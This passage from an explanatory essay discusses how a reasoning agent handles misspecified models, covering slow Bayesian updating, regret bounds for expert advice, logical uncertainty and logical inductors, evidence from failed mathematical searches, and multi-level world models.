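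Slower updating has limits too. In the example with the fair coin, a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the odds from 940 billion to one to about 16 to one, but the odds can still grow without limit as the flips continue. Jewson adds that a single learning rate generally can't correct the uncertainty about all of a model's parameters at once.

### Competing with the best model in the pool

Research on prediction with expert advice does not assume that any model is true. The "experts" are any sources of forecasts, and the aim is to predict nearly as well as the best of them on every possible sequence. Sterkenburg presents the Bayesian mixture as a way to combine such forecasters, and the mixture's regret bound is a guarantee of this type.

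Sterkenburg compares the approach to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove that induction will succeed, but hoped to show that it succeeds if any method does. The regret bound supports a version of this claim for the methods in the pool, but it doesn't guarantee that any of them is good. In the example with the fair coin, the mixture stays within the guaranteed 1 bit of the better model in the pool, but still loses about 270 bits more than "fair coin", which isn't in the pool.

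The constant bound holds for log loss. For the number of wrong guesses, a standard method reduces an expert's weight by a fixed percentage after each error and then follows an expert picked at random according to the weights. With N experts and n guesses, its expected number of errors exceeds that of the best expert by at most

√(n ln N / 2)

For 1,000 trading rules and 12,600 days, this is about 209 errors. If the best rule is right on 55% of days, the agent can expect to be right on at least 53.3%. To get this guarantee, the agent should reduce a rule's weight by only about 6% for each error, and by less if the record is longer. Slow updating therefore helps here even without assuming anything about how the data arise.

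An agent can also put the loss it cares about into the trade-off that justifies Bayes' rule. Jewson reports a proof by Wenxin Jiang and Martin Tanner that weighting models by their classification errors, instead of their log loss, improves predictions under misspecification. But the agent then has to decide how much weight to give each error relative to the prior. With log loss, the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 fixes this weight, but other losses have no natural scale.

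### Uncertainty within and between models

If one model gives heads a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, an even mix of the two forecasts heads with probability 0.5, as does a single "fair coin" model. The uncertainty in the mix is mostly between the models, because the agent doesn't know which to trust, while all the uncertainty in the "fair coin" forecast is within the model.

An equal mix of two models, one giving heads a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, gives the first flip the same 0.5 chance of heads as a "fair coin" model. The forecasts differ as soon as data arrive. If the first flip lands heads, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, so the mix gives another head a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, while the "fair coin" forecast stays at 0.5. The mix also gives a probability of about 35% that ten flips will all land the same way, compared with 0.2% under "fair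 coin". An insurer who used the single-flip forecast to price cover against ten losses in a row could charge far too little.

Manfred used this distinction to describe what a simplified model leaves out. Such a model may give probabilities for the possible outcomes, but those probabilities don't include the agent's uncertainty about whether the model is any good. The agent has to compare several models to account for that uncertainty.

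Comparing models may still not be enough. After 10,000 flips of the fair coin, an agent with the 40% and 60% models is nearly certain which of them to trust, even though both are wrong by ten percentage points. An agent can't detect an error that all its models share by looking at how much they disagree, which is why Sprenger's engineer needs knowledge from outside the model.

### Facts that are too costly to compute

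Some uncertainty remains even if an agent has the true model. In *Questions of reasoning under logical uncertainty* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein discuss a Rube Goldberg machine, a needlessly complicated device that takes in a ball and drops it into one of several chutes. One person may be unsure where the ball will come out because they haven't seen the machine's design. Another may know the design and all the relevant physics but still have logical uncertainty, because they lack the time to work out the result.

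Standard probability theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about the result of a calculation it hasn't done. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2. A statement must be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian would have to be as sure of the claim as of 1 + 1 = 2, which nobody can be without calculating the digit.

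Manfred's example is the last digit of the googolth prime, where a googol is 10^100. Primes above 5 can't end in an even digit or a 5, which leaves 1, 3, 7 and 9. In the long run, primes end in each of these four digits equally often, so a sensible forecast gives each a probability of 25%. This forecast has a log loss of 2 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for one that treats all ten digits as equally likely. Manfred suggested that a predictor could learn such forecasts from a collection of solved problems. Its best model would be a program that computes the answer for easy problems, and a rule of thumb like the one for primes for hard ones.

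Garrabrant and colleagues gave the first general method with strong guarantees for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. A slow process proves theorems one after another. A method of setting prices is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

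This requirement leads to sensible forecasts. Suppose 7 makes up 10% of the digits of π and no fast method can predict the distant digits. If the price of "the nth digit is a 7" stayed at 15 cents, a trader could keep selling shares and make an average profit of 5 cents on each. A logical inductor must therefore bring the price close to 10 cents for large n, well before anyone could compute the digits. By similar reasoning, it learns many other patterns long before they are proved. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) write in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the method also learns patterns in observations if it has enough time to compute.

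The method resembles a mixture of models, except that it combines traders. Each day, the algorithm combines the efficient trading strategies it has listed so far, each with a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combination can gain almost nothing. The algorithm is computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call it "ultimately impractical". It uses computing time inefficiently and doesn't choose which questions to work on. Its guarantees apply only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that may take.

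A commenter on *Embedded World-Models* made a more general objection, that good practical methods don't approximate ideals such as Solomonoff's mixture and logical inductors. Solomonoff's mixture does as well as any computable predictor but isn't computable, and a logical inductor does as well as any fast strategy but is too slow to be one itself. A strong chess player may choose the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and weighs their advice by past results, but the strong player isn't following that procedure even roughly. Another commenter replied that chess programs do use a shortened version of an ideal procedure. They search a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the game, and estimate how good the resulting positions are.

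### Are failed searches evidence in mathematics?

Many experts believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not to find. Manfred described one reason for this belief as a form of induction. People have searched long and hard for a fast algorithm for the hardest of these problems, and the simplest explanation of their failure is that none exists. He asked whether this was the right way to reason.

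Failed searches for an algorithm are evidence that none exists, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the searches were to succeed if one did. Suppose there have been 500 attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of finding an algorithm if one exists. The probability that they would all fail is then 0.7%, so the failures are about 150 times as likely if there is no algorithm. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that all the attempts relied on ideas that could never have worked. The failures are then only about twice as likely if there is no algorithm, and further attempts of the same kind add almost no evidence. The agent is again uncertain between models, because it doesn't know whether to trust the one in which searches are informative.

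The Exponential Time Hypothesis shows that the concern is justified. Many results in complexity theory assumed that no algorithm could solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time, but AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found one. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Earlier searches had evidently missed ideas that people could understand quickly once they knew where to look.

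The refutation leaves P versus NP open, because the running time that Brunner and colleagues give for the new algorithms is still far above polynomial. It should still make us less confident in arguments from past human failures. But if AI systems that can find such algorithms also search for a polynomial-time one and fail, their failure will be stronger evidence that none exists than the earlier failures were.

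Checking many examples is another kind of mathematical induction in this everyday sense, and its record is also mixed. Garrabrant and colleagues opened their paper with the Riemann hypothesis as a conjecture with a good deal of evidence behind it. Mathematicians had checked trillions of cases before Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it in November 2026 with the company's AI, Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the computer-checked proof as correct. But a standard formula for the number of primes below x gives too high a figure for every x that anyone has checked directly, and John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it gives too low a figure infinitely often. The smallest known case is near 10^316.

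The logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees every example of a general statement confirmed should become certain of it in the limit. Manfred wondered whether an inductive approach to mathematics would meet this requirement, and noted that the requirement appears too strong because it forces the reasoner to give some true statements a probability of zero. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski that no computable method can even approximate one proposal of this type.

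### Believing the laws of physics without using them

Exact coarse-grainings let an agent use a simplified model and still believe the laws of physics, as Manfred wanted, but most useful simplifications are inexact. Suppose an agent has learned the laws but predicts the Rube Goldberg machine's behavior with a rule of thumb about rolling balls. It shouldn't conclude that the machine breaks the laws just because its best practical model doesn't include them.

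A Bayesian mixture works badly here if the agent treats the laws and the rule of thumb as rival hypotheses. The agent can't run the exact laws on the whole machine, so it gets no forecasts from them to compare with the ball's path. If the rule of thumb predicts well, it could end up with all the weight.

Logical uncertainty is a better description. The laws and the machine's design determine where the ball will go, and the rule of thumb gives probabilities for the result of calculating this from the laws and the design. The agent can believe the laws completely and still use the rule. If the ball keeps landing in a chute to which the rule gives a low probability, the agent should normally revise the rule, not the laws.

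The laws can also correct the rule directly. Suppose the rule gives three chutes probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, but the third is higher than the ball's starting point. If the ball starts at rest and the machine has no motor, spring, falling weight or other source of energy, the ball can't reach the third chute. The agent can check this without simulating the machine, and should change its forecast to 50%, 50% and 0%.

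A multi-level world model would store detailed and simplified descriptions and how they are related. An agent could then use a model that needs little computation for most forecasts and switch to a more accurate one when necessary. Astronomers already do this with gravity. Einstein's theory implies that Newton's law is nearly exact for slow objects in weak gravity, and astronomers can use it to calculate how large the error will be elsewhere. They can therefore believe Einstein's theory, use Newton's law for most orbits and add a correction for Mercury.

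The levels of description don't have to form a single hierarchy. A comment on *Embedded World-Models* suggests grouping the same people into families for one purpose and into organisations or ideologies for another. None of these descriptions is more fundamental than the others, and a model that combined them would waste computation on details irrelevant to a particular question.

Connecting models in this way is difficult in practice. Another commenter cites Paul Davis's work on military simulations at the research organisation RAND, which found that people usually build detailed components for particular purposes, with assumptions they don't always write down, so the components may not work together. MIRI lists multi-level models among the unsolved problems for agents that are part of the world they predict. Physicists worked out how the two levels fit together for gravity, but an agent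 that learns its own simplified models would have to find out for itself when each one fails.
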